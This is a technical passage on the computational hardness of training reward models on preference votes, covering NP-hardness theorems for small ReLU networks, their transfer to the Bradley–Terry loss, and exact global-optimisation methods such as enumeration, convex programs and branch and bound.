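Ge and colleagues propose a rule, leximax Copeland, that works for any number of features and avoids the search over rankings. An option's Copeland score is the number of other options it beats by majority vote. The rule gives first place to the option with the highest score among those that some linear reward can rank first. It then fills each later place in the same way, keeping the earlier choices fixed. They recommend a version, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that allows only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. The Bradley–Terry optimum does not guarantee this.

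Each test of whether an option can take the next place is a linear program, as described above. Its inequalities encode the places already filled, that option's lead over the remaining options, and the unanimous preferences. With $m$ options there are at most $m$ tests for the first place, $m-1$ for the second and so on, or $m(m+1)/2$ in total, which is 55 for ten options and 8,515 for 130. Each program has one unknown per feature and at most one inequality per pair of options, so the procedure takes polynomial time even if the number of features grows.

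The rule takes little computation because it fills the places one at a time and never revisits an earlier one. It does not try to minimise total disagreement, so the hardness proofs do not apply to it. Ge and colleagues point out that it needs only the majority's preference on each pair and the pairs on which all voters agree, not complete rankings. They suggest estimating these from samples, or fitting a separate linear reward to each voter's comparisons to fill in the missing ones. Data in which each reply appears in a single comparison do not directly provide either the majority preferences or the unanimous pairs.

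## Proofs that fitting a small network exactly is hard

For linear rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss is easy to minimise, and only minimising the disagreement count is hard. For a small network, finding the exact optimum is hard even with smooth losses, because the difficulty comes from the reward class. Most of the proofs concern regression, where the network should output a target $y_i$ for each data point $x_i$. Preference data contain votes instead of targets, but votes can encode targets, so several of the theorems carry over to Bradley–Terry fitting.

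The theorems differ in the kind of unit, the loss, the number of features, the width and the number of outputs, and changing one of these can turn a hard problem into an easy one.

### Threshold units

A threshold unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds some value, and 0 otherwise. Blum and Rivest published the best-known theorem about such units in 1989. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states it for a network with two hidden threshold units, a third at the output, and inputs that are each 0 or 1. Deciding whether any weights let this network classify a given list of examples without error is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. The number of inputs can grow, while the number of hidden units stays at two.

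Some papers cite this theorem as proof that training ReLU networks is NP-hard. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) write in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that it is unclear to them how the ReLU result would follow from the theorem. Threshold and ReLU networks compute different functions, so a dataset that two threshold units cannot fit may be easy to fit with two ReLUs.

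Boob, Dey and Lan (2018) proved in *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* that it is NP-hard to exactly fit a network in which two hidden ReLUs feed a third ReLU at the output. Reward models normally have no ReLU at the output, since it would give many options the same reward of zero. The theorems closest to reward models cover networks whose output is a plain weighted sum of the hidden units.

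### One ReLU

The smallest such network is a single unit without an offset, $\max(0, w\cdot x)$. Goel and colleagues prove that minimising its squared error is NP-hard when the number of features can grow. Their proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest subsets from a list $T_1,\dots,T_M$ that together contain every element of some universe.

The unit has one weight $w_i$ for each subset, with $w_i=-1$ if the subset is picked and $w_i=0$ if not. Each data point then amounts to an equation that the weights should satisfy:

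$$\max\Big(0,\;1+\sum_{T_i\ni u}w_i\Big)=0\quad\text{for each element }u,\qquad \max(0,\;\gamma+w_i)=\gamma\quad\text{for each subset }T_i.$$

The constants 1 and $\gamma$ enter through an extra feature because the unit has no offset. The first equation holds once the picked subsets cover $u$. The second fails for every picked subset, which adds $\gamma^2$ to the error however negative the weight becomes, because the ReLU is flat below zero. If $\gamma$ is at most $1/M$, covering an element requires at least one weight of $-\gamma$ or lower, so spreading small negative weights over many subsets cannot avoid the full $\gamma^2$ error. If the element points are repeated often enough, leaving an element uncovered adds more error than covering it. The lowest possible error then determines the size of the smallest cover.

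Accepting a near-optimal error doesn't make the problem much easier. By reducing from a harder relative of set cover, Goel and colleagues show that, for $m$ data points with $n$ features, it is NP-hard to come within a factor of $(nm)^{1/\mathrm{poly}\log\log(nm)}$ of the lowest squared error. This factor grows faster than any fixed power of $\log(nm)$.

Fitting is easier when a fixed additive error is allowed. If the weight vector has length at most 1, an algorithm can come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest average squared error in time polynomial in the size of the data, multiplied by a factor of $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. Goel and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve the order of this exponent, assuming their new hypothesis about how hard it is to find dense parts of a graph. Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the exponent by about four.

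The set-cover proof uses one feature for each subset, so it does not show what happens when there are few features. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier study this case for one ReLU with an offset in *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021). Their loss is $|\text{error}|^p$ for any finite $p$, including $p=0$, which counts the points that the unit does not fit exactly. All targets are 0 or 1.

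The proof starts from a graph whose vertices have $k$ colours and asks whether it contains a clique, a set of vertices all adjacent to one another, with one vertex of each colour. Each colour gets two features, and its vertices become points on a circle in those features, with target 1. If two vertices cannot both be in the clique, the midpoint between their points appears many times with target 0. A ReLU that is positive at both vertices is also positive at the midpoint, so fitting both produces a large error. The ReLU can therefore fit only vertices that can all be in the clique together. With $N$ vertices, an error of $N-k$ is possible exactly when the clique exists.

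Because this proof needs only $2k$ features, it yields a lower bound on the running time. One can train a single ReLU by trying every way a hyperplane can divide the $n$ data points, of which there are about $n^d$ for $d$ features. Froese and colleagues show that no algorithm brings the exponent below the order of $d$, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. This is the conjecture that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula with three terms per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The one exception among the losses is the largest single error, which takes polynomial time to minimise with any number of features.

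Deciding whether one ReLU can fit all the targets *exactly* is also easy. A positive target $y_i$ requires $w\cdot x_i=y_i$, a target of zero requires $w\cdot x_i\le 0$, and a linear program can check these conditions. Fitting one ReLU is therefore hard only when no choice of $w$ fits every target exactly.

### Two or more units

Goel and colleagues prove that, for every fixed width $k\ge 2$, it is hard to decide whether a network of $k$ units without offsets can fit the data exactly when the number of features is allowed to grow. The core of their proof, which they take from a 1998 paper by Vu, reduces graph colouring to regression.

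A triangle shows how it works. Each vertex has its own feature, so the three vertices are the points $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, all with target 1. The edges are $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, all with target 0. Suppose for now that all output weights are $+1$. At each vertex point some unit must be on, and we can treat that unit as the vertex's colour. If two vertices had the same colour, their shared unit would have positive weights on both features, so it would also be on at the edge between them, where the output should be zero. An exact fit therefore needs at least as many units as the graph needs colours, which is three for a triangle. Three units suffice if unit $j$ has weight $1$ on feature $j$ and $-1$ on the other two.

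Deciding whether two colours are enough is easy for ordinary graphs but NP-hard for hypergraphs, where an edge can join three vertices and the only rule is that they can't all have the same colour. That is why the hardness begins at two units. Negative output weights could cancel an unwanted positive output, so Goel and colleagues add data points that a network of width $k$ can fit only if all its output weights are positive.

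Goel and colleagues note that if all output weights must be positive, known results on approximate colouring imply that finding an exact fit can remain NP-hard even when the network is allowed any larger constant number of units than necessary. They could not extend this result to networks with both positive and negative output weights.

The triangle also shows that a hardness proof for units without offsets need not cover the usual small MLP, which has them. Let $s$ be the sum of the three features. With an offset and a negative output weight, two units fit all six points through $\max(0,s)-2\max(0,s-1)$, which is 1 at the vertices and 0 at the edges.

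### Two features are enough

With a fixed number of features, a linear reward can produce only polynomially many rankings, so even the disagreement count becomes easy to minimise. Fixing the number of features does not help small networks in the same way. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (Froese and Hertrich, 2023) proves that deciding whether an exact fit exists is NP-hard with only two features and one output. The network's units have offsets, and the loss can be any function that is zero only at an exact fit. The width is part of the problem's input and grows with the data. Adding features that are always zero extends the theorem to any larger number of features.

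The building block is a function they call a levee. Seen from above, it is a straight strip across the plane. The function is 0 outside the strip, rises to 1 at one edge, stays there, and falls back to 0 at the other edge. Writing $[t]_+$ for $\max(0,t)$, four ReLUs produce a levee of slope $s$:

$$[u+2]_+-[u+1]_+-[u-1]_++[u-2]_+,\qquad u=x_2-s\,x_1.$$

Each unit creates one crease, a line along which the function bends. Froese and Hertrich place about 35 data points so that any function that fits them with only four creases must be a levee with one of two or three prescribed slopes. This makes the choice of slope discrete, although the weights are continuous.

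These choices encode a logical formula in which every clause has three variables and exactly one of them must be true. Each clause has a levee with three possible slopes, each selecting a different variable as the true one. Each variable has a levee with two possible slopes, for true and false. Another data point, with target 1, lies where the levee for "this clause selects $v$" would cross the levee for "$v$ is false". The output there would be 2 if both levees passed through the point and 0 if neither did, so an exact fit needs exactly one of them. The clause therefore selects $v$ precisely when $v$ is true.

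The proof turns a formula with $m$ clauses and $n$ variables into $38m+33n$ data points and a network with $4(m+n)$ units. The example that Froese and Hertrich draw, with three clauses and five variables, becomes 279 points and 32 units. The proof also works with threshold units, using only half as many units.

Froese and Hertrich prove another theorem for a fixed width of four and a growing number of features $d$. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether two hyperplanes can separate two sets of points, $Q$ and $P$, so that every segment from a point of $Q$ to a point of $P$ crosses at least one hyperplane. Points in $Q$ have target 1 and points in $P$ have target 0. Extra data points close to both ends of each segment force the network to bend downwards somewhere on the segment and upwards somewhere else. A network with four units has at most two creases of one kind, upward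 or downward, and those creases separate the sets. Under the exponential time hypothesis, deciding whether four units can fit $n$ points exactly therefore takes time of order $n^{\Omega(d)}$, so the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d$. The same holds for any larger fixed width.

### Two outputs and the existential theory of the reals

Some versions of the training problem are probably harder than every problem in NP. The class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. For its hardest problems, called $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete, a correct solution may involve numbers that can't be written down briefly, so the solution may not be a short proof that one exists.

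Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, proved that training is $\exists\mathbb{R}$-complete for two-layer networks whose units output their weighted sum unchanged. Their proof depends on leaving out some connections between units. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, observed that these instances would be easy if all connections were present, and proved the same result for fully connected ReLU networks with two inputs and two outputs. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), later work extends part of this result to activation functions that are not algebraic, for which the training problem might be undecidable.

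Froese and Hertrich point out that the proof for two outputs does not work for a network with one output, such as a reward model. With one output, one can multiply each unit's input weights by the size of its output weight, leaving only the output weight's sign. Given these signs and the activation pattern, an exact fit is a set of linear conditions on the remaining weights, which a linear program can check. The exact-fit problem with one output is therefore in NP. With two outputs, each unit has two output weights, and one rescaling cannot remove both, so products of unknown weights remain.

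| Theorem | Units | Outputs | Loss | Features | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and Rivest | Threshold, with threshold output | 1 | Any misclassification | Growing | 2 |
| Boob and colleagues | ReLU, with ReLU output | 1 | Exact fit | Growing | 2 |
| Goel and colleagues | ReLU, no offset | 1 | Squared error | Growing | 1 |
| Goel and colleagues | ReLU, no offset | 1 | Exact fit | Growing | Any fixed width from 2 |
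| Froese and colleagues | ReLU | 1 | Error to any finite power | Growing | 1 |
| Froese and Hertrich | ReLU | 1 | Exact fit | 2 | Growing |
| Froese and Hertrich | ReLU | 1 | Exact fit | Growing | Any fixed width from 4 |
| Abrahamsen and colleagues | Identity, some connections missing | Part of the input | Error below a threshold | Part of the input | Part of the input |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | ReLU | 2 | Error below a threshold | 2 | Growing |

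### From targets to votes

An elementary argument turns the exact-fit theorems into theorems about preferences. Pick one data point $x_0$ as an anchor and let voters compare every other point with it. As in the earlier example with three options, the loss on each pair is lowest only at the reward gap for which the predicted probability equals the vote share. Now let the share of voters who prefer $x_i$ to the anchor be

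$$s_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(y_i-y_0)}}.$$

The best gap is then $y_i-y_0$. The total loss equals the entropy floor if and only if every gap takes its best value, that is, when the network fits every target up to one added constant, which the constant $\beta$ in its output can supply. Anyone who could tell whether a network of a given width can reach the entropy floor could therefore tell whether it can fit the targets exactly.

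Hollender and Kraiczy use the same fact to prove their theorem about networks and Pareto optimality. They construct a dataset for which some network can produce the rewards that would fit best without any restriction to networks. They conclude that every optimal network gives the options those same rewards, up to a constant.

Two details need checking before a theorem carries over. First, the regression networks above have no constant $\beta$, and adding one could make a hard problem easy. It does not in Froese and Hertrich's proofs, because those proofs count creases and a constant adds none. In the colouring proof, the origin can serve as the anchor. Units without offsets all output zero there, so the gap between $x_i$ and the anchor is the sum of the units' outputs at $x_i$.

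Second, it must be possible to write the vote shares as exact fractions. A target of 1 above the anchor gives a share of $e/(1+e)$, about 73.1%, which is irrational, so no finite group of voters can split in exactly that way. But multiplying all targets by the same positive number does not affect whether an exact fit exists, because one can multiply the output weights by it too. If the targets are 0 and $\ln 3$ instead of 0 and 1, and the anchor has target 0, the vote shares are exactly 1/2 and 3/4, so four voters per pair are enough.

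More generally, if all the targets are whole numbers, multiplying them by $\ln 2$ gives a target of $m$ the share $2^m/(1+2^m)$. Writing this share takes a number of digits proportional to $m$. A theorem therefore carries over whenever its targets are whole numbers of polynomial size.

Froese and Hertrich's targets are all 0 or 1, so both of their theorems carry over. Deciding whether a network can reach the entropy floor of the Bradley–Terry loss is NP-complete with two features and a width that grows with the data. With four units and $d$ features, the same decision takes $n^{\Omega(d)}$ time, assuming the exponential time hypothesis. Both results cover the usual small MLP, with offsets and output weights of either sign. The logical formula with three clauses and five variables becomes 278 comparisons with the anchor, or 1,112 votes.

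The colouring proof also works for any fixed width of two or more, if the units have no offsets and their output weights are positive. A vertex option beats the origin by three votes to one, and an edge option ties with the origin.

The hardness theorems for a single ReLU do not carry over in this way, because a linear program can decide whether one unit fits all the targets. Those theorems depend on how imperfect fits compare under squared error or another power of the error. Imperfect fits compare differently under the Bradley–Terry loss, so a hardness proof for one unit under that loss would need a separate construction.

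### An example on a line

Suppose four options have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and each option is named by its value. Voters compare options 1, 2 and 3 with option 0, and the shares who prefer them to option 0 are 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4, respectively. If the reward of option 0 is zero, the best rewards for options 1, 2 and 3 are $\ln 3=1.099$, $0$ and $1.099$. The entropy floor is $0.562+0.693+0.562=1.818$, to three decimals.

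Three units reach the floor:

$$f(x)=1.099\,[x]_+-2.197\,[x-1]_++2.197\,[x-2]_+.$$

Two units cannot fit the four points, although a zigzag through them needs only two bends. The reward has to rise between 0 and 1, fall between 1 and 2, and rise again between 2 and 3, so the three straight pieces must have positive, negative and positive slopes. On a line, a ReLU unit is on either everywhere to the right of its bend or everywhere to the left of it. If both units are on towards the right, the first piece is flat because neither unit is on there. If both are on towards the left, the last piece is flat. If they are on towards opposite sides, the slope of the middle piece is either zero or the sum of the two outer slopes, so it cannot be negative when the outer slopes are positive.

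The same reasoning gives the lowest loss that two units can reach. If the rewards do not rise, fall and rise, at least one of three conditions holds: the reward of option 1 is at most zero, the reward of option 2 is at least that of option 1, or the reward of option 3 is at most that of option 2. The lowest losses under these conditions are 1.949, 1.885 and 1.885 respectively, and two units can reach 1.885.

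| Width | Best rewards of options 1, 2 and 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.079 |
| 1 | 0.693, 0.693, 0.693 | 1.910 |
| 2 | 0.511, 0.511, 1.099 or 1.099, 0.511, 0.511 | 1.885 |
| 3 | 1.099, 0, 1.099 | 1.818 |

At width two, there are two global minima that are not copies of each other. One ranks option 3 highest and the other ranks option 1 highest, so even a perfect optimiser could return either.

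On a line, we can tell whether a small network can fit the data exactly by counting bends. In the plane, each crease is an infinite line, so a unit that helps fit one group of options also affects options far away. The hardness in Froese and Hertrich's proof comes from this effect, because the slope that suits one group has to be compatible with the choices made at all the others.

### What the theorems leave open

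These are worst-case results. Goel and colleagues call their datasets "pathological" because they built them to encode combinatorial problems, and they stress that efficient algorithms may exist under assumptions about the distribution or structure of the data. There is no reason to expect embeddings of chatbot replies to look like levees at prescribed angles. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* concludes more narrowly that the existence of good weights is no general reason to expect an optimiser to find them with realistic resources, and this lesson does apply in practice.

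The theorems also concern networks with fewer units than data points. Froese and Hertrich note that a network with at least as many units as points can fit any targets exactly, provided that identical points have identical targets. Such a network can also reach the entropy floor of any votes against an anchor. A developer can therefore avoid the hard instances by using a larger network, though it may generalise differently to new replies.

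The transferred theorems also concern only the exact optimum. For regression, Froese and Hertrich observe that hardness at zero error rules out approximation within any factor, since any multiple of zero is zero. This does not hold for the Bradley–Terry loss, whose floor is above zero. With vote shares of 1/2 and 3/4, giving every option the same reward already comes within 24% of the floor. Only the excess over the floor is hard to approximate within a factor, and a small excess may not matter to a developer. The second derivative of the loss on one pair is at most 1/4, so a network that misses every target by 0.1 exceeds the floor by at most 0.00125 per pair. Its predicted vote shares are off by at most 2.5 percentage points. Froese and Hertrich leave open how the number of features and units affects the computation needed for such additive approximations.

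The votes may also be unrealistic. Ge and colleagues model each voter as ranking the options by a linear function of their features. On the line, such a voter prefers either all of options 1, 2 and 3 to option 0 or none of them, so the three vote shares would be equal and the pattern 3/4, 1/2, 3/4 could not occur. The two-feature construction has the same problem if the anchor is the lowest of the points on its vertical axis. Linear voters would then give every other point on that axis the same share, but the proof requires shares of both 1/2 and 3/4 there.

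However, linear voters can produce the votes for the triangle, for example four voters with weights $(-2,1,1)$, $(1,-2,1)$, $(1,1,-2)$ and $(1,1,1)$. Three of the four prefer each vertex option to the origin, and exactly two prefer each edge option. Two ReLUs without offsets cannot reach the entropy floor on these votes, but three can. The votes of linear voters can therefore require more units than the network has, although a single triangle does not prove that the problem is hard for linear voters.

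## Algorithms that certify a global minimum, and what they cost

The hardness theorems rule out an exact method that is fast on every dataset, but slow exact methods exist and finish on small problems. These methods produce a network and, unlike gradient descent, a lower bound on the loss of every network in the class. If the network's loss equals the lower bound, the network is a global minimum. If its loss is higher, the difference is the most that a better search could reduce the loss.

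### One convex problem for each activation pattern

Arora, Basu and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, gave an exact algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. To remove the products of weights, it first moves the size of each output weight inside the unit, the same rescaling that puts the exact-fit problem in NP:

$$\alpha\max(0,\;a\cdot x+\eta)=s\max(0,\;\tilde a\cdot x+\tilde\eta),\qquad \tilde a=|\alpha|\,a,\quad \tilde\eta=|\alpha|\,\eta.$$

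Only the sign $s$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, remains outside. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Choose a sign for each unit.
2. For each unit, choose a hyperplane split of the options into an "on" group and an "off" group.
3. Find the weights with the lowest loss, subject to $\tilde a\cdot x+\tilde\eta\ge 0$ for every option in a unit's on group and $\tilde a\cdot x+\tilde\eta\le 0$ for every option in its off group.
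4. Repeat for every combination of signs and splits, and keep the best network.

Every network matches at least one combination, so the search covers all networks. Within a combination, each unit's output is linear in its weights for inputs in its "on" group and zero for inputs in its "off" group.

Arora and colleagues state their theorem for convex losses that compare each output with a target. The Bradley–Terry loss compares two outputs with each other, but the argument still works. For a chosen option $c$ and a rejected option $r$,

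$$f(r)-f(c)=\sum_{i\text{ on at }r}s_i(\tilde a_i\cdot x_r+\tilde\eta_i)-\sum_{i\text{ on at }c}s_i(\tilde a_i\cdot x_c+\tilde\eta_i),$$

which is linear in the unknown weights once the signs and splits are fixed. The loss is convex in such differences, so step 3 is a convex problem. (The objective printed in the paper adds a separate loss for each active unit. The loss should apply to the sum of the units' outputs.)

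As with linear rewards, the loss may have no minimum for some combinations, but a solver can still approach the infimum. One can also limit the weights, as Hollender and Kraiczy do in their theorem on networks. If every parameter is at most $W$ in size, every absorbed weight is at most $W^2$ in size. These limits are linear too, so step 3 remains convex.

In the earlier example of four options on a line, a threshold can split the options in eight ways, including all on and all off. Two units therefore have 64 patterns and four choices of signs, which makes 256 convex problems. In one of them, a unit with a negative sign is on only for option 0, and a unit with a positive sign is on only for option 3. The rewards of options 0 to 3 are then $-u$, $0$, $0$ and $v$, with $u$ and $v$ at least zero. The loss is lowest at $u=0.511$ and $v=0.588$, where it equals 1.885, the two-unit minimum found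 earlier. None of the other 255 problems has a lower minimum.

### Counting the patterns

If 27 options have two features each and no three lie on a line, there are 351 ways for a line to separate them into two non-empty groups. A unit can be on for either group, which gives 702 patterns, and it can also be on for every option or for none, which brings the total to 704. (Arora and colleagues' count leaves out the last two, which doesn't affect their result.) Two units together have $704^2=495{,}616$ patterns, and five have about $1.7\times10^{14}$.

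The choice of signs multiplies these numbers by 4 and 32. Since the units are interchangeable, one can skip combinations that differ only in the order of the units, which leaves 991,936 convex problems for two units and about $4.6\times10^{13}$ for five. At a thousand per second, solving them all would take 17 minutes for two units and nearly 1,500 years for five. The individual problems are tiny, and even with five units each has only 15 unknowns and 135 inequalities.

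More features make the count grow even faster:

| Features | Splits of 27 options by one unit | Patterns, width 2 | Patterns, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 2,916 | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 704 | 495,616 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 3 | 5,904 | 34,857,216 | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 4 | 35,804 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 5.9 × 10²² |
| 26 or more | 134,217,728 | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁴⁰ |

In the last row, the geometry allows every subset of the options to be an on group. The same is true for any dataset of up to 4,097 options in general position when the embedding has 4,096 features.

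For $n$ options, $d$ features and $k$ units, Arora and colleagues bound the running time by $2^k n^{dk}$ times a polynomial. This is polynomial in $n$ when $d$ and $k$ are fixed, but the exponent grows with the product $dk$. With two features, doubling the number of options multiplies the work by roughly 16 for two units and roughly 1,000 for five. Only distinct options count toward $n$, because further votes on the same options add terms to the loss but no new patterns.

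Arora and colleagues asked whether another algorithm could run in time polynomial in both the amount of data and the width when the number of features is fixed. Froese and Hertrich's hardness theorem for two features has since shown that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Enumeration was for a long time an algorithm only on paper. He, Miao and Little (2025), in *Deep-ICE*, complain that nobody had implemented it in eight years and that its pseudocode assumes a ready-made list of splits. Their own program generates the splits from hyperplanes through data points and minimises the number of misclassified points. On a graphics processor, it searched 122,468,448,960 configurations within minutes. That number is exactly the count for two hidden units and 704 points in the plane: 247,456 lines through two points, about 30.6 billion pairs of lines, and four orientations of each pair. (It is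 a coincidence that 704 is also the number of splits of 27 points.)

This speed does not carry over to Bradley–Terry fitting. The method of He and colleagues works best for a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, because the splits alone determine whether that output is positive. In a ReLU network with output weights of both signs, the sign of the output also depends on the sizes of the weights. For example, $\max(0,x+1)-c\max(0,x)$ has the same splits for every positive $c$, but at $x=2$ it is positive for $c=1$ and negative for $c=2$. The Bradley–Terry loss always depends on the sizes of the rewards, so each pattern still requires solving its own convex problem.

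### A single convex program for wide networks

Enumeration picks a split for every unit, so the number of patterns grows exponentially with the width. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, avoid this by putting all possible splits into one convex problem, whose solution determines which units the network has.

Their method relies on weight decay, a penalty that developers often add to the loss to keep weights small. For units with input weights $u_j$ and output weights $\alpha_j$, the penalty is

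$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j\left(\|u_j\|^2+\alpha_j^2\right).$$

An offset counts as one more input weight, on a feature that always equals 1. Multiplying $u_j$ by a positive number and dividing $\alpha_j$ by it leaves the function unchanged, so in the best network each unit has the scaling that minimizes its penalty. At that scaling, $\|u_j\|=|\alpha_j|$ and the penalty is $\lambda\|u_j\||\alpha_j|$, which is $\lambda$ times the length of the unit's absorbed weight vector.

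If two units have the same sign and split, one can replace them with a single unit whose absorbed weight vector is the sum of theirs. The sum satisfies the same inequalities, so the new unit has the same split and produces the same rewards as the pair. Its penalty is no larger, because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The best network therefore needs at most one unit per split and sign.

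So let $v_i$ be the absorbed weights of the positive unit for split $i$, and $w_i$ those of the negative one. Let $X$ be the matrix of the options' features, and let $D_i$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each option in the on group and a 0 for each of the others. The convex program is

$$\min_{v,w}\;L\Big(\sum_i D_iX(v_i-w_i)\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\big(\|v_i\|+\|w_i\|\big),$$

with the inequalities that keep each $v_i$ and $w_i$ consistent with split $i$. The last term is a group penalty. Because it adds up lengths without squaring them, it tends to set entire vectors to zero, and each vector that remains becomes one hidden unit.

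Pilanci and Ergen prove their main theorem for squared error and state that it extends to any convex loss. The Bradley–Terry loss meets this condition if $L$ is a function of the whole list of rewards, with one row of $X$ for each option. Using one row for each comparison, with the difference between two feature vectors as its features, works for linear rewards but not for a ReLU network, because the network's output on a difference is generally not the difference between its outputs. The argument for merging units depends only on the rewards and the penalty, so it also holds for pairwise losses. Weight decay also ensures that the minimum exists, although it is the minimum of the penalised loss rather than of the Bradley–Terry loss alone.

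For 27 options in the plane, the program has 4,224 unknowns and 38,016 inequalities, which a standard solver can handle. Pilanci and Ergen bound the running time by a constant times $d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r}$, where $r$ is the rank of $X$. The bound doesn't depend on the width, but $r$ is in the exponent. In the plane with offsets, $r=3$ and the time grows at most as $n^9$. With thousands of features, the program is far too large to write down.

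This doesn't contradict the hardness theorem for two features, because the developer can't choose the width. The program's optimum matches the best network of width $m$ only if $m$ is at least the number of units in the solution, which may be as large as $n+1$, or 28 in the example. Limiting the network to $k$ units would require a constraint that at most $k$ of the vectors are nonzero. That constraint is not convex, since averaging two networks with $k$ units each can give a network with $2k$. On the four options on the line, with very small weight decay, the program reaches a loss close to the entropy floor of 1.818 with at least three units, but it doesn't provide a way to reach 1.885 with two.

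The convex program still provides a lower bound for small networks. Pilanci and Ergen obtain one from its dual, a related maximisation problem whose every feasible value is a lower bound at any width. In practice, this becomes a test of whether a new unit would help. Let $g_j$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward of option $j$, and suppose that

$$\Big|\sum_j g_j\max(0,\,u\cdot x_j)\Big|\le\lambda\quad\text{for every }u\text{ of length 1}.$$

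If a network passes the test, any small unit added to it increases the weight-decay penalty by at least as much as it reduces the loss on the comparisons. Since $L$ is convex, no network of any width can then have a penalised loss below $L(r)-g\cdot r$, where $r$ is the list of current rewards. At a stationary point, this bound equals the network's own penalised loss, so a stationary point that passes the test is a global minimum. The test requires solving one small convex problem for each split and sign, or 1,408 problems for the 27 options. If a network fails, adding a unit would lower its penalised loss, but it may still have the lowest penalised loss of any network of its width.

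### Convex training on preference data

Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, apply the convex program to chatbot preferences. Their method, COALA, freezes a language model and trains a two-layer ReLU network on the model's features (4,096 for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model). It first solves the convex program with squared error, treating the preference data as a classification problem. It then freezes the hidden layer and refits the output weights by logistic regression, which is also convex.

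The experiments covered six language models, with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and datasets of 7,708 to 65,606 preference pairs. For the Llama model on the largest dataset, COALA used 17.6% as much computation as DPO. The resulting chatbots did about equally well on AlpacaEval 2, an automated benchmark, with length-controlled win rates of 40.9% and 40.7%. On UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the win rates were 20.6% for COALA and 18.9% for DPO.

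Feng and Pilanci compared optimisers by training the first-stage classifier with both their convex solver and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent. The convex solver gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. For the Llama model on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 57.7% with the convex solver and 51.2% with AdamW. These results are consistent with AdamW stopping at worse solutions, but neither method optimised accuracy directly, and a poorly chosen step size could have the same effect.

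COALA's guarantees apply to the separate convex objective of each stage, so it doesn't certify a global minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss for a network. The first stage uses a different loss and only a random sample of the splits. Sampling is unavoidable because the largest dataset has 59,045 training pairs, and for that many points in general position with 4,096 features, the number of possible splits would have more than 6,000 digits. Leaving out splits can only raise the program's minimum, so that minimum is no longer a lower bound. Feng and Pilanci cite work showing that the difference is small or zero under certain conditions. The second stage keeps the hidden layer fixed, and its logistic regression uses the network's output on a single input, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss uses the difference between two replies' rewards.

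### Branch and bound

Enumeration solves every convex problem, even those that could not contain the best network. Branch and bound can discard groups of problems without solving each one. *A Decomposition-Based Data-Driven Branch-and-Bound Approach for Black-Box Global Optimization* (2026) describes the spatial version, which divides the possible solutions into regions and computes a lower bound on the loss in each, usually by replacing the loss with a convex function that lies below it. The loss of the best solution found so far is an upper bound on the global minimum. If a region's lower bound is above this upper bound, the region can't contain the global minimum, so the algorithm discards it. The algorithm divides the remaining regions further and stops when the gap between the lowest lower bound and the upper bound is below a chosen tolerance.

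For the one-unit network with three options, splitting the range of weights once, at zero, is enough to certify the global minimum. Suppose gradient descent has found the weight 2.197, with a loss of 1.018. The loss is at least 1.304 for negative weights, so the algorithm can discard them. For positive weights, the lower bound is 1.018, which the known solution attains.

Larger problems need many more divisions. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to use such a search to minimise a function over a box, with fast bounds for neural networks and gradient descent for the upper bounds. In that setting the network is usually fixed and only a few inputs vary, whereas in training all the weights vary. A network of width five with inputs in the plane has 15 absorbed weights, and halving the range of each one once produces 32,768 regions. With a 4,096-feature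 embedding as input, a network of the same width has 20,485 absorbed weights.

Mixed-integer programming divides the activation patterns instead of the weights. It introduces a variable $z$ for each unit and option that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). If $t$ is the unit's weighted sum, $h$ its output, and $M$ a number larger than $|t|$ can ever be, four linear inequalities express the ReLU:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge t,\qquad h\le t+M(1-z),\qquad h\le Mz.$$

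The constraints force $h=t$ when $z=1$ and $h=0$ when $z=0$. With 27 options and five units, there are 135 of these $z$ variables, plus five variables for the signs. To get a lower bound, the solver lets each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex once the signs are fixed. It then branches by setting one $z$ to 0 in one region and to 1 in another.

The first lower bound is usually weak. If all the weights are zero and every $z$ is 1/2, the inequalities allow each $h$ to be anything from 0 to $M/2$, independently for each option. When $M$ is large enough, the relaxed problem can therefore give the options any rewards, and its minimum is the loss of the best unrestricted rewards. For two units and the four options on the line, the solver starts with a lower bound of 1.818 and has to raise it to 1.885 by branching. A smaller $M$ gives better bounds but excludes networks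 with large weights. In the worst case, the solver visits every pattern.

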